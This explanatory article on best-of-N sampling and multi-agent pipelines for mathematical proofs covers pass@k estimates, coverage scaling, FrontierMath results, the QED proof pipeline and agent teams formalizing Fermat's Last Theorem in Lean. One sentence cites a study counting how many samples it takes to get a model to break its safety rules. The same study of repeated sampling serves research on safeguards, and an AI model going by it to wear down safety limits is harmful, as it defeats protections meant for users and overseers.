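# Best-of-N sampling and multi-agent swarms: two ways of getting solutions to hard mathematical problems from language models

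## Ways of spending computing power on one problem

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece partly by chance. Two attempts at the same hard mathematical problem can therefore differ, and a user with more computing power can run more attempts. In best-of-N sampling, the model works on the problem N separate times, and a person or a program keeps the best answer. In a multi-agent pipeline, several copies of the model work on the problem together and exchange findings and criticism. A pipeline with hundreds or thousands of copies is called a swarm.

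In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that about 10,000 cooperating copies of a language model had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. A month later it released 372 more mathematical results. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), it credited almost all of them to a single agent and a single prompt (the text that a user gives to a model). "One agent" and "one prompt" are less precise terms than they sound, so the two approaches may differ less than these descriptions suggest.

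### Tokens, samples and agents

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token is a short string of characters, often a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer of T tokens is the product of the probabilities of its draws:

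P(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

where every factor also depends on the prompt. Even if each token drawn had a probability of 0.9, a particular answer of 1,000 tokens would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, so two long runs almost never match word for word. Most of the differences are only wording, but a few of them are forks. Suppose that a model starts a proof by induction in 70% of runs and by some other route in the remaining 30%, and that only the other route works. Everything after the fork depends on the draw made there, and at least seven runs in ten will fail however carefully the model writes the rest.

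Most software for running language models has a temperature setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs are nearly identical and there is little point in doing a second one.

Chance also affects much easier work than proofs. The programmer Simon Willison reported a test in which a model attempted 169 sums, one for each combination of number lengths from 1 to 13 digits, and got 167 right. One failure paired a 2-digit number with an 8-digit number, and the other paired a 12-digit number with a 9-digit number. Willison expected a second run to give different results, since the model had tried each sum only once. The failures are consistent with chance, because a limit on the model's ability would more likely have shown up among the longest numbers.

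A sample, or attempt, is one complete run of a model or system on a problem, started from scratch. A second run that begins with notes from the first continues the same work, so it is not a new sample.

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It writes a request to use a tool, for instance to run code or search a library of papers. Software carries out the request, and the model reads the result before it writes its next step. This software, called the harness, also supplies the prompts, the tools, any memory that outlasts a single step, and the rule for when to stop. The same model can get quite different results in different harnesses, so testers try to use the same harness when they compare models. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a new family of models, reports scores on ExploitBench, a test of cyberattack skills. OpenAI ran every model on this test in the same harness with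 five seeds. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, so five seeds amount to five samples.

Test-time compute is the computation used to run a trained model on a problem. The budget is the total test-time compute allowed for one problem. Tokens are the most direct unit for measuring it, and they can be converted into money. In July 2026, OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT‑5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. Clock time is a poor substitute when several agents work in parallel, because sixteen agents running for ten minutes can use as many tokens as one agent running for 160 minutes. When OpenAI published the speed and cost of its own multi-agent runs, it measured only the lead agent's time but counted the tokens of all the agents.

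A verifier is a person, model or proof checker that judges a candidate solution. The best-known proof checker in this field is Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs so that a computer can check every step. If the check succeeds, the proof is correct for the theorem as written in Lean, but people still have to make sure that this is the theorem they meant.

### Three questions that tell the methods apart

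Attempts at a problem can run independently or communicate with each other. If they run independently, a mistake in one attempt cannot mislead the others, but a useful lemma found in one cannot help them either. Attempts that communicate can build on the best findings so far, but they can also all pursue an attractive idea that leads nowhere.

Methods differ in when the work is checked. A check at the end can only accept or reject the work, so if a proof goes wrong on its third page, everything the model wrote after that is wasted. Checks along the way use some of the computing power but give the model a chance to repair the error.

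Choosing the final result from several attempts can take expertise that the model lacks. OpenAI entered solutions to First Proof, a set of research problems that mathematicians put to AI systems, and acknowledged that for some of the problems it presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". This is best-of-N sampling with a person making the selection, so part of the credit for such a result belongs to the person who could recognise the good proof.

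The answers to these questions separate five methods.

| Method | Do the attempts communicate? | When does checking happen? | Who or what chooses the final result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single run | There is only one attempt | After the run, if at all | Nobody; the output is the result |
| Best-of-N sampling | No | After the samples finish | A selection rule: a person, a model, a proof checker or a majority vote |
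| One agent revising after feedback | There is one line of work, and each draft builds on the last | After each draft | The harness, which stops when the verifier accepts a draft or the budget runs out |
| Multi-agent pipeline | Yes | During the work and at the end | Usually a lead agent, often with a verifier |
| Independent teams of agents | Within a team, but not between teams | Inside each team, then across the teams' results | A selection rule that compares the teams' results |

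The distinction between a single run and a revising agent is not entirely clear, because current models reread and correct their own text within one run. The third row of the table is only for feedback from outside that text, such as an error message from Lean or a referee's objection.

Running independent teams is best-of-N sampling with a whole team in place of a single model. A sample is one run of a model or system, so a run with 10,000 agents can count as one sample of a swarm. A success rate therefore describes the whole system that produced it. If a swarm solves half its problems with one sample each, the same model on its own might solve far fewer.

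Real projects sometimes combine these methods or switch between them. OpenAI used at least two for its First Proof entries. Besides picking the best of several attempts, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts had commented on them, and sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. The Navier–Stokes effort switched methods partway through. It began with separate groups of agents that could communicate only within their own group. Later, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and used those insights in prompts to guide the successful group, so the groups were no longer independent samples.

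### One product, several lines of thought

Some products run several lines of reasoning in parallel but return a single answer. One example is Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini models. When Google DeepMind reported a gold-medal score for Deep Think at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it said the mode explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before giving a final answer. Deep Think resembles a small multi-agent pipeline if it combines solutions while they are still in progress, but is closer to best-of-N sampling if it only merges or ranks finished ones.

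xAI's Grok 4 Heavy seems closer to best-of-N sampling than to a multi-agent swarm. According to *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, by the research group Epoch AI, xAI suggested that anyone could roughly approximate it by sampling the ordinary Grok 4 several times and taking the best solution. OpenAI's Pro mode is harder to classify. OpenAI's announcement of GPT‑5.6 recommends the Pro version for "the highest-quality results on complex tasks" but doesn't explain how it produces them.

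To a user, all three look like a single run. For Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison on 48 research-level problems, testers typed a simple prompt into each product's web app and graded the answers by hand. GPT‑5 Pro solved 13%, one problem more than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and Grok 4 Heavy solved fewer than either. Epoch AI grouped the three products under "compute-intensive model settings", a sensible label because it doesn't specify how they work internally. Scores on the test have since risen steeply, with OpenAI reporting 83% for GPT‑5.6 Sol on a later version.

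The definition of a sample can handle such products if one request to the product counts as one sample of that product, however many runs of the model it uses internally. A request to Deep Think is therefore not one sample of the underlying Gemini model, and Deep Think's score is not the success rate of a single run of that model. If a product follows eight lines of reasoning and picks well among them, it can solve problems on which most single runs fail. This difference matters a lot to someone who wants to know how often the model finds a proof in a single run, though someone deciding which product to buy can ignore it.

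### One agent that starts others

OpenAI sells GPT‑5.6 with two high-effort settings that fall in different rows of the table. With "max", one agent gets more time to explore alternatives, run checks and revise its approach. With "ultra", four agents work in parallel by default. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 91.9% with ultra and 88.8% without it. On SEC-Bench Pro, a security test, it scored 74.3% with ultra and 71.2% without it. Ultra also uses more tokens, so these gains don't show that four agents do better than one with the same number of tokens. OpenAI offers something similar to outside programmers, whose software can send one request and have the model start sub-agents, run them at the same time and merge their work into one reply.

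OpenAI announced that GPT‑5.6 Sol Ultra, using this setup and a single prompt, had proved the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. The conjecture is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. It says that every graph without a bridge (an edge whose removal would split a connected part of the network in two) has a collection of closed loops that together use each edge exactly twice. For example, the outlines of a cube's six faces use each of its edges twice, because every edge borders two faces. OpenAI published the full prompt as *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*.

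OpenAI used a single prompt that let the system run up to 64 agents at once. In the early rounds, most agents were to work without knowing which approach was currently favoured, and to exchange ideas only after each had developed its own far enough to expose the gaps. "Adversarial" agents were to check every candidate proof throughout for listed errors, such as covering an edge the wrong number of times or implicitly assuming the conjecture. A root agent was to launch new rounds, redirect the others and return only a complete proof that had passed these checks. The run therefore began much like best-of-N sampling and continued as a multi-agent pipeline.

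The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* says the run took just under an hour with 64 sub-agents in parallel, or up to about 64 agent-hours of work. OpenAI had asked the system to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. The statement on the use of AI in *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* credits the proof "entirely" to GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. This is accurate, but readers may wrongly take the name to mean a single model working alone.

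The phrase "one prompt" also does not specify how many times the prompt was submitted. A user could submit the same prompt twenty times, publish the one answer that is correct, and truthfully say that the proof came from one prompt, although the method was best-of-20. OpenAI's prompt document does not include the number of times the company submitted the text. The phrase does not limit how much help the prompt can contain, either. OpenAI's prompt told the system to assume that a complete affirmative proof existed, so the system did not have to search for a counterexample.

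Scientific American reported an allegation about the Navier–Stokes work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with a colleague. He claimed that rumours of their method had reached OpenAI and that its researchers then finished the job "with a single prompt". OpenAI denies having seen any of their work before its public release, and says it used thousands of agents and several rounds of prompts. Whichever account is right, the number of prompts does not show how large the run was.

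The description "one agent" raises the same doubts. The agent may start sub-agents, it may run on a product that reasons in parallel internally, and its operator may have restarted it many times. Knowing the computing budget narrows the possibilities. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said the average result in its October release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, converted this very roughly to 1 to 20 million tokens and ruled out a swarm of 10,000 agents. The arithmetic supports them, since even 20 million tokens would give each agent only 2,000, about three pages of text. But 64 agents would each get more than 300,000 tokens from the same 20 million, so the budget alone cannot rule out a run like the one that proved the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture.

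## Best-of-N sampling and how its success rate is calculated

Best-of-N sampling is simple enough to do by hand in a chat window. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a model, a harness and a prompt, and keep them the same throughout.
2. Start N independent samples.
3. Let each sample run until it produces an answer or reaches its token limit.
4. Apply the selection rule to the answers and keep the one it prefers.

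Sampling can sometimes stop before all N samples are drawn. If a proof checker selects the answer, sampling can stop at the first proof that passes. With majority voting, which keeps the most common final answer, it can stop once one answer is so far ahead that more votes are unlikely to change the result. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, tested such a rule for majority voting with a small open model on competition problems. An average of three samples per problem matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched that of a fixed hundred.

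### The chance that at least one sample is correct

Take a single problem, and let p be the probability that one sample solves it. This is the problem's pass@1. One sample fails with probability 1 − p. The samples are independent, so k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds, which gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the probability p that a single sample is correct is 10%, five samples have a 41% chance of including a correct one, and 22 samples have a 90% chance. If p is 1%, a 50% chance takes 69 samples and a 95% chance takes 299. For small p, the number of samples needed for a 95% chance is about 3/p.

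Nobody knows p in advance, so testers run the model n times, count the c correct runs and estimate pass@k from those. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average. Suppose p is one half and a tester uses two runs to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%. A quarter of the time both runs fail and the formula gives 0%. Half the time one run succeeds and it gives 75%. In the remaining quarter both succeed and it gives 100%. The estimates average 62.5%.

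Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used an estimate without this bias:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs that all failed. The fraction is the share of groups of k runs that contain no correct answer. In the two-run example, the estimate is 0% when both runs fail and 100% otherwise, so it averages 75%, which is the correct value.

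For 20 runs with 2 correct and k = 5, there are C(20, 5) = 15,504 possible groups of five runs, and C(18, 5) = 8,568 of them contain no correct run. The pass@5 estimate is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or about 0.45. The estimated pass@1 for the same runs is 0.10, and putting that into the simpler formula gives 0.41.

An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. If a model succeeds in 2 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for p is about 1% to 32%, which corresponds to a pass@5 between about 6% and 85%. Chen and colleagues ran their model 200 times on each of 164 programming problems, and estimated pass@k only for k up to 100. Averaging over many problems also reduces the error, since errors on individual problems partly cancel.

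The calculation is valid only for independent samples from the same system. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises the misuse of n to mean the number of test cases run on one program. Twenty tests show how much of a program works, but the program is still only one sample.

### Coverage and the accuracy of the chosen answer

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. It equals pass@k averaged over the problems, and is the success rate best-of-N sampling would have if the selection rule never missed a correct answer. Chen and colleagues compare such a rule to an oracle that knows the tests in advance.

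Adding samples cannot lower coverage, because a correct answer still counts however many wrong ones are added, but it can lower the accuracy of the chosen answer. Komiyama and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 42 in 70% of samples and 105 in the other 30%. If 105 is correct, a single sample is right 30% of the time. With 11 samples, the chance that at least one is right rises to 98%, but the chance that a majority vote picks the right answer falls to 8%, and it keeps falling as the number of samples grows.

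In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a version of OpenAI's early coding model Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples, coverage was 77.5%. When the testers kept only the sample whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model, the success rate was 44.5%. This rule did better than random choice but achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain.

The gap between coverage and the success rate after selection grows with the number of samples. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled a small Llama 3 model from Meta up to 10,000 times on each of 128 competition problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best result from majority voting or a separate scoring model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The extra samples mainly added correct answers to problems that the model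 rarely solved, and a correct answer that appears a few times in 10,000 cannot win a vote. For problems written in Lean, the checker could pick out a rare correct proof, so higher coverage led to a higher success rate. Most selection rules for ordinary written proofs are less reliable than the Lean checker.

Coverage can also overstate what a model has worked out if the answers are easy to guess. On a multiple-choice test with four options, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time. Brown and colleagues therefore read the reasoning in 105 samples with correct final answers to school-level word problems, and judged it sound in more than 90% of them.

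The guarantee that coverage never falls assumes that extra samples do not take resources from the others. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes a case where they did, in a mathematics competition with 50 problems and a five-hour limit on one processor. Using majority vote, a small open model scored an average of 31 with eight samples per problem, but scored 26 with 32 samples. Each sample had less time, and the accuracy of single samples fell from 61% to 52%.

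### Why coverage of a whole benchmark grows slowly

Brown and colleagues found that coverage of a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, keeps rising over a very wide range of sample counts. The smallest models had some of the steepest gains. One with 160 million parameters went from 0.27% coverage with one sample to 57% with 10,000 on the competition problems. In many cases each tenfold increase in samples added a similar amount of coverage, which is slow progress for ten times the computation.

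This is odd, given the formula for a single problem. If half of all samples fail, ten samples all fail only about once in a thousand times. The chance of failure on one problem shrinks exponentially, by the same factor with every sample. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual problems do behave like this, using the data of Brown and colleagues. Yet average coverage over the benchmark followed a power law:

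−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are constants for a given model and benchmark. When coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of problems still unsolved. If b is 0.3, ten times as many samples cut that share only in half.

This happens because problems differ in p. A benchmark might have an easy problem that the model solves in half its samples, a hard one it solves in 1 out of 100, and a very hard one it solves in 1 out of 10,000.

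| Samples per problem | Easy (p = 50%) | Hard (p = 1%) | Very hard (p = 0.01%) | Average coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 9.5% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

Each column follows the exponential formula exactly, but the average rises by only 15 to 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of samples. Ten samples are enough to solve the easy problem, and most of the later gain comes from problems on which the model fails in almost every attempt.

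On a large benchmark, a model given k samples per problem will almost certainly solve each problem whose single-sample success rate p is far above 1/k and miss each one whose p is far below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If the share of problems with p below x is proportional to x^b for small x, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that such a tail of very hard problems produces a power law and, under mild conditions, is necessary for one.

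They also found a case without the tail. In tests of how many attempts it takes to get a model to break its safety rules, one Llama model did so on every prompt within the sampling budget, and its curve rose faster than any power law. The benchmark in the table would eventually do the same, because the slow climb lasts only while there are harder problems left to solve, and 100,000 samples would bring its coverage above 99.9%.

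Putting a benchmark's average score into the formula for one problem therefore gives the wrong coverage. The average pass@1 in the table is 17%, which would predict 84% coverage after ten samples, but the true figure is 37%. To forecast coverage, a tester needs to know how p varies among the problems. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the success counts on individual problems and used it to predict the power law. On artificial data with a known answer, this method matched the accuracy of fitting the average curve while using 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples.

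### Repeated runs on FrontierMath

The FrontierMath benchmark consists of original problems with answers that a program can check. Tiers 1 to 3 range from difficult undergraduate problems to ones a young researcher might face, and Tier 4 is research-level. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so guesses are rarely correct. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT‑5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3.

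| Runs (N) | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling N (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

If GPT‑5's chance of success had been 29% on every problem, 32 runs would have solved practically all of them, but they solved only 134. The problems evidently fell into a group GPT‑5 could solve fairly often and a large group it almost never solved. Each doubling of the number of runs also added less than the one before, so the success rate grew more slowly than in many of the curves Brown and colleagues had measured. Epoch AI extrapolated the shrinking gains and guessed that GPT‑5 would never get past 50%, though it acknowledged that a very slow rise without limit would look much the same.

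As a check, the researcher picked ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT‑5 another 100 times on each. All 1,000 runs failed. This rules out a large number of unsolved problems that GPT‑5 could solve in, say, 5% of samples, but it is weak evidence about problems with much lower success rates. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. Then p is 1/1,024, and an even chance of success takes about 700 samples. Even if all ten problems had been of this kind, there was a 38% chance that all 1,000 runs would fail.

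Epoch AI also pooled these results with 95 other runs of various models. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, mostly by model, and at least two groups solved 140 of the 165 problems. GPT‑5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other group did. Epoch AI estimated that even running all these models an unlimited number of times would solve less than 70% of the problems.

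Part of that apparent ceiling came from errors in the benchmark. If the answer key is wrong, a correct solution is marked wrong no matter how many samples are drawn. The 2025 estimate assumed errors in at most 10% of problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of problems across all four tiers. In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five. A model could still get credit on some of the flawed problems, so it is impossible to tell from these counts how far the ceiling would have moved.

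Newer models have since far surpassed it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a product announcement from September 2026, reports a score of 98% on the corrected Tier 4. When Epoch AI launched that tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. According to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), GPT‑6 Astra also solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem. Coverage over all models and runs is therefore 100%, although GPT‑6 Astra's own score, 97.6% before rounding, still includes a miss. According to the same report, the model solved two of the 68 open problems in a newer set, which are stated in Lean and each require a complete proof.

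A 2026 model thus did far better on the hardest tier with one attempt at each problem than GPT‑5 did on the easier tiers with 32. The corrections make an exact comparison difficult, but they are much too small to explain the difference. The 2025 ceiling limited what repeated attempts could achieve with those particular models.

### What makes another sample less useful

Independent samples can still be very similar, and most may differ only in wording. If a model tries the one workable approach to a proof in 1 sample out of 500, and completes it half the time, the probability p that a sample succeeds is 0.1%. Out of 1,000 samples, about 998 will try other approaches, and most of those may repeat a few familiar ones.

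A higher temperature makes the samples more varied. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample but 0.8 for a hundred. At 0.8 the average sample was worse, but the added variety made it more likely that at least one would be correct, which is enough for a problem to count as covered. Brown and colleagues relied on temperature alone and suggested that other sources of variety might work better, such as giving each sample a slightly different prompt.

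Nitarach tried mixing different prompts in the 50-problem competition, using a larger open model. The usual method, a majority vote over eight samples with the same prompt, averaged 39.3 correct answers over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Three mixtures of prompts, with instructions such as "work backwards" or "try small cases first", scored 40, 40 and 38. These scores are too close to the usual method's average to show a clear benefit or harm.

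The reason for trying varied prompts was that shared errors make votes less informative. Nitarach expresses this as an effective number of votes:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of two samples. If ρ is 0.3, eight samples are worth only 2.6 independent votes, and no number of samples is worth more than 3.3. Nitarach estimated ρ separately for 19 combinations of model and problem, got a negative value every time, and concluded that temperature had already removed the correlation. But the estimates cannot support this conclusion. The formula used for them always simplifies to −1/(N − 1), whatever the model answered. It gives −0.143 for eight samples and −0.5 for three, which are exactly the values in the paper. The competition scores remain useful evidence that varied prompts didn't help, but the reason is still open.

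Gaps in knowledge that all the samples share also limit best-of-N sampling. If a proof depends on an obscure lemma that the model doesn't know and cannot rediscover, p is close to zero and sampling again hardly helps. A different model may have the same gap, as the overlap in Epoch AI's pooled runs suggests. Adding a tool such as web search can help more. In those runs, 16 attempts by ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the pool with web search, solved 14 problems that no other group had solved. Epoch AI thinks search is the likely reason, because some FrontierMath problems require the solver to adapt little-known results.

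For an unsolved research problem, p may also be positive but too small to be useful. Brown and colleagues took their title from the monkeys that would eventually type any given text by hitting keys at random. A language model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability would eventually write every proof, but this could take more samples than any budget would cover. At GPT‑5.6 Sol's price of $30 per million output tokens, an attempt with ten million output tokens costs $300. A 95% chance of success then costs about $90,000 if p is 1%, and about $9 million if p is 1 in 10,000.

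If every sample so far has failed, we can't tell whether the model would solve the problem rarely or never. After 100 failed samples, p could still be as high as 3%, or it could be zero. A modest improvement in the model can help far more than a larger N. In Epoch AI's ten-step example, raising the chance of getting each step right from 50% to 80% cuts the number of samples needed for a 50% chance of success from about 700 to 7.

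## How multi-agent pipelines work on a proof

Unlike best-of-N sampling, a multi-agent pipeline can keep the correct steps of a failed proof. After one agent drafts a proof, other agents look for wrong steps, and the next draft starts from their report.

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source pipeline that takes the statement of a research problem and tries to return a complete written proof without human help. Each part of the pipeline is meant to prevent one of seven recurring failures that the team saw when coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex attempted research-level proofs. The pipeline has a simple mode, which drafts and corrects whole proofs, and a decomposition mode for harder problems, which plans the proof first.

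### From the literature search to the decision to stop

QED begins with a literature survey, which it passes to the provers, the agents that write proofs. Language models often invent theorems or misquote real ones, and a proof built on an invented theorem can look sound. An and colleagues found that, without a separate agent to check citations, strong models made such errors in a high percentage of them. QED therefore requires the prover to quote each theorem exactly, give its source and show that its conditions hold.

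In decomposition mode, an agent called the decomposer then splits the problem into intermediate claims and records which claims depend on which. Each claim has to be precise, such as a specific bound on a function rather than "the function grows slowly." The decomposer also marks the claims it expects to be hardest to prove.

Splitting a proof into lemmas can save a great deal of computation. In Epoch AI's ten-step example, where the model gets each step right half the time, writing the whole proof takes 1,024 attempts on average. If the model can prove the first five steps as one lemma and the last five as another, each lemma takes 32 attempts, or 64 in total. A split into nine steps and one would take 514. *Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. The number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of steps in the largest piece, so pieces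 of equal size are best.

The saving depends on knowing a split that works and being able to recognise a correct proof of each lemma. Prover Agent writes its proofs in Lean, so the Lean checker can verify them. Prover Agent also tries lemmas that may never appear in the final proof, to help it find a split. To show that n² + an is even whenever a is odd, for instance, it might first prove the cases a = 1 and a = 3 and look for a pattern.

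Next, the pipeline writes the proof. In QED's simple mode, up to three different models can each write a proof in parallel, so a gap in one model's knowledge does not necessarily stop the system. In decomposition mode, a single prover follows the plan. A pipeline with many agents may therefore make only one attempt at a time, with the agents taking turns in different roles. In both modes, provers must tag every step that is original and difficult and write it out in full. Without that rule, models tended to explain routine steps at length and skip over hard ones with words like "clearly".

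Criticism comes next, in six phases:

1. Compare the statement that the proof establishes with the original problem, word by word. Models sometimes prove an easier statement, for example by adding an assumption.
2. Check that the proof covers every part of the problem and is more than a sketch.
3. Look up each citation, and check that the source contains the theorem and that the theorem applies.
4. Check that the subgoals together prove the main claim, with no gaps or circular arguments.
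5. Apply any extra rules that human experts have supplied.
6. Check the logic and the calculations step by step.

One agent handles the first five phases and another handles the sixth, because a single agent given all six tended to miss serious errors. The sixth phase takes a lot of compute, so QED runs it only on proofs that have passed the other five. QED gives both agents the problem and the finished proof but not the prover's working. A model that has just written a proof tends to accept its own argument, and An and colleagues found that the same model could still overlook subtle flaws when checking the proof in a separate session.

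In early tests, models often dropped a whole strategy at the first difficult step, and after many rounds they had explored several strategies without finishing any. In decomposition mode, an agent called the regulator decides how much of a failed attempt to keep. It reads the criticism and asks for a new proof under the same plan, changes to the plan, or an entirely new plan. The decomposer sees the earlier plans and the reasons they failed. Simple mode has no regulator, and the prover just receives the previous proof and the criticism.

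When simple mode has produced several proofs, a selector agent compares them and their reports and picks one. In both modes, a final agent then decides from the reports whether to accept the proof or continue. QED limits the number of rounds. In decomposition mode, a typical setting allows three proofs per version of a plan, two revisions per plan and three plans in all. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* explains that such loops need a limit because the drafts go back and forth without improving if the writer cannot fix what the checker objects to. On an open problem, the statement may be false, and then no draft could pass a sound check.

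### QED's results on open problems

Seven experts or groups of experts gave QED 18 research projects for which they knew of no solution. Some came from their current work, and others were well-known open problems. QED solved five projects without expert guidance during the runs.

| Field | Mode | Approximate cost | Expert's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | Decomposition | $1,000 | Comparable to papers in the *Electronic Journal of Probability* |
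| Probability | Decomposition | $200 | PhD-level work |
| Algebraic geometry | Decomposition | $100 | Elegant and "moderately difficult" |
| Fluid equations (three problems) | Simple for one, decomposition for two | $600 | Comparable to papers in the *Journal of Differential Equations* |
| Inverse problems | Simple | $50 | Comparable to papers in the *Journal of Mathematical Analysis and Applications* |

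The costs total $1,950, or $390 per solved project, excluding the 13 projects that QED failed to solve. In the runs where GPT‑5.5 checked the proofs, it accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and the experts accepted all 17.

The pipeline's contribution is harder to tell because the underlying models are strong. For the two probability projects, An and colleagues also gave each problem to GPT‑5.5 Pro five times with a single prompt, and all ten answers left out essential steps. QED's simple mode failed on both problems too. It kept changing strategy and never produced more than 10 pages, while the successful proofs from decomposition mode ran to 20 and 15 pages.

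This is only modest evidence for the pipeline. Even if each attempt had a 30% chance of success, five in a row would fail 17% of the time. The five prompts also probably cost far less than the $1,000 QED spent on one of the problems, and the comparison favours QED because An and colleagues chose two problems it had already solved. Removing parts of the system gave more specific evidence. Without the tags for difficult steps, the prover worked out an easy lower bound in full and only sketched the harder upper bound. Without the citation check, one proof relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished notes. These cases show that such failures occur, but two problems are too few to show how often each safeguard matters.

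Every successful run used the same model in all roles, so none of the five successes relied on the safeguard of combining models with different strengths.

### Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem

QED uses a handful of agents, which can work from a few shared documents. Much larger teams need to keep track of who is doing what. Anthropic tested two ways of doing this on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and the agents had to formalize it, which means writing a complete version in Lean.

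In August 2026, dozens of agents using an internal Claude model took 11 days to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* says that several earlier attempts had failed after the agents lost track of the state of the project. The *Prove2Me* project page (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, adds that the agents had duplicated work. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform where people and agents can work on the same Lean proof.

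*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a bottleneck that arises when many agents edit one ordinary Lean project. The files depend on one another, so a change to one file forces Lean to recheck everything built on it. Large projects therefore merge changes one at a time, and the changes queue up. Prove2Me stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof and never changes the statement, so one agent can prove theorem B assuming lemma A while another agent is still proving A. A shared graph records these dependencies, and agents use it to find unproved statements that are ready for work. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for existing lemmas before writing new ones.

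The agents also checked one another's work. According to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Anthropic's day-by-day account of the run, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones. On the third day, an agent abandoned its planned proof after another pointed out that it had wrongly assumed a bound on the denominators of certain coefficients. On the fourth day, an agent found that a lemma labelled as a few days' work depended on a deep theorem that the team expected to take months.

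People wrote the one-line statement of the final theorem and no other mathematics. They occasionally set priorities, with messages such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, repeated the task with 1,000 agents and without Prove2Me.

| | First team | Second team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
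| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About one-seventh of that |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | A general-purpose database and Git |
| Direction from people during the run | Occasional priorities | None |

One agent led 999 helpers, and Anthropic told it to split up the problem and assign the parts. All the agents could read and write to a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. Many agents could write to it at once. They used Git, a standard system for combining changes to files, for the Lean code. Each agent worked on its own copy and asked to merge finished proofs into the main version, where a grading program checked them. The only messages from outside were 19 automatic reminders that gave the time left and encouraged the lead to keep going.

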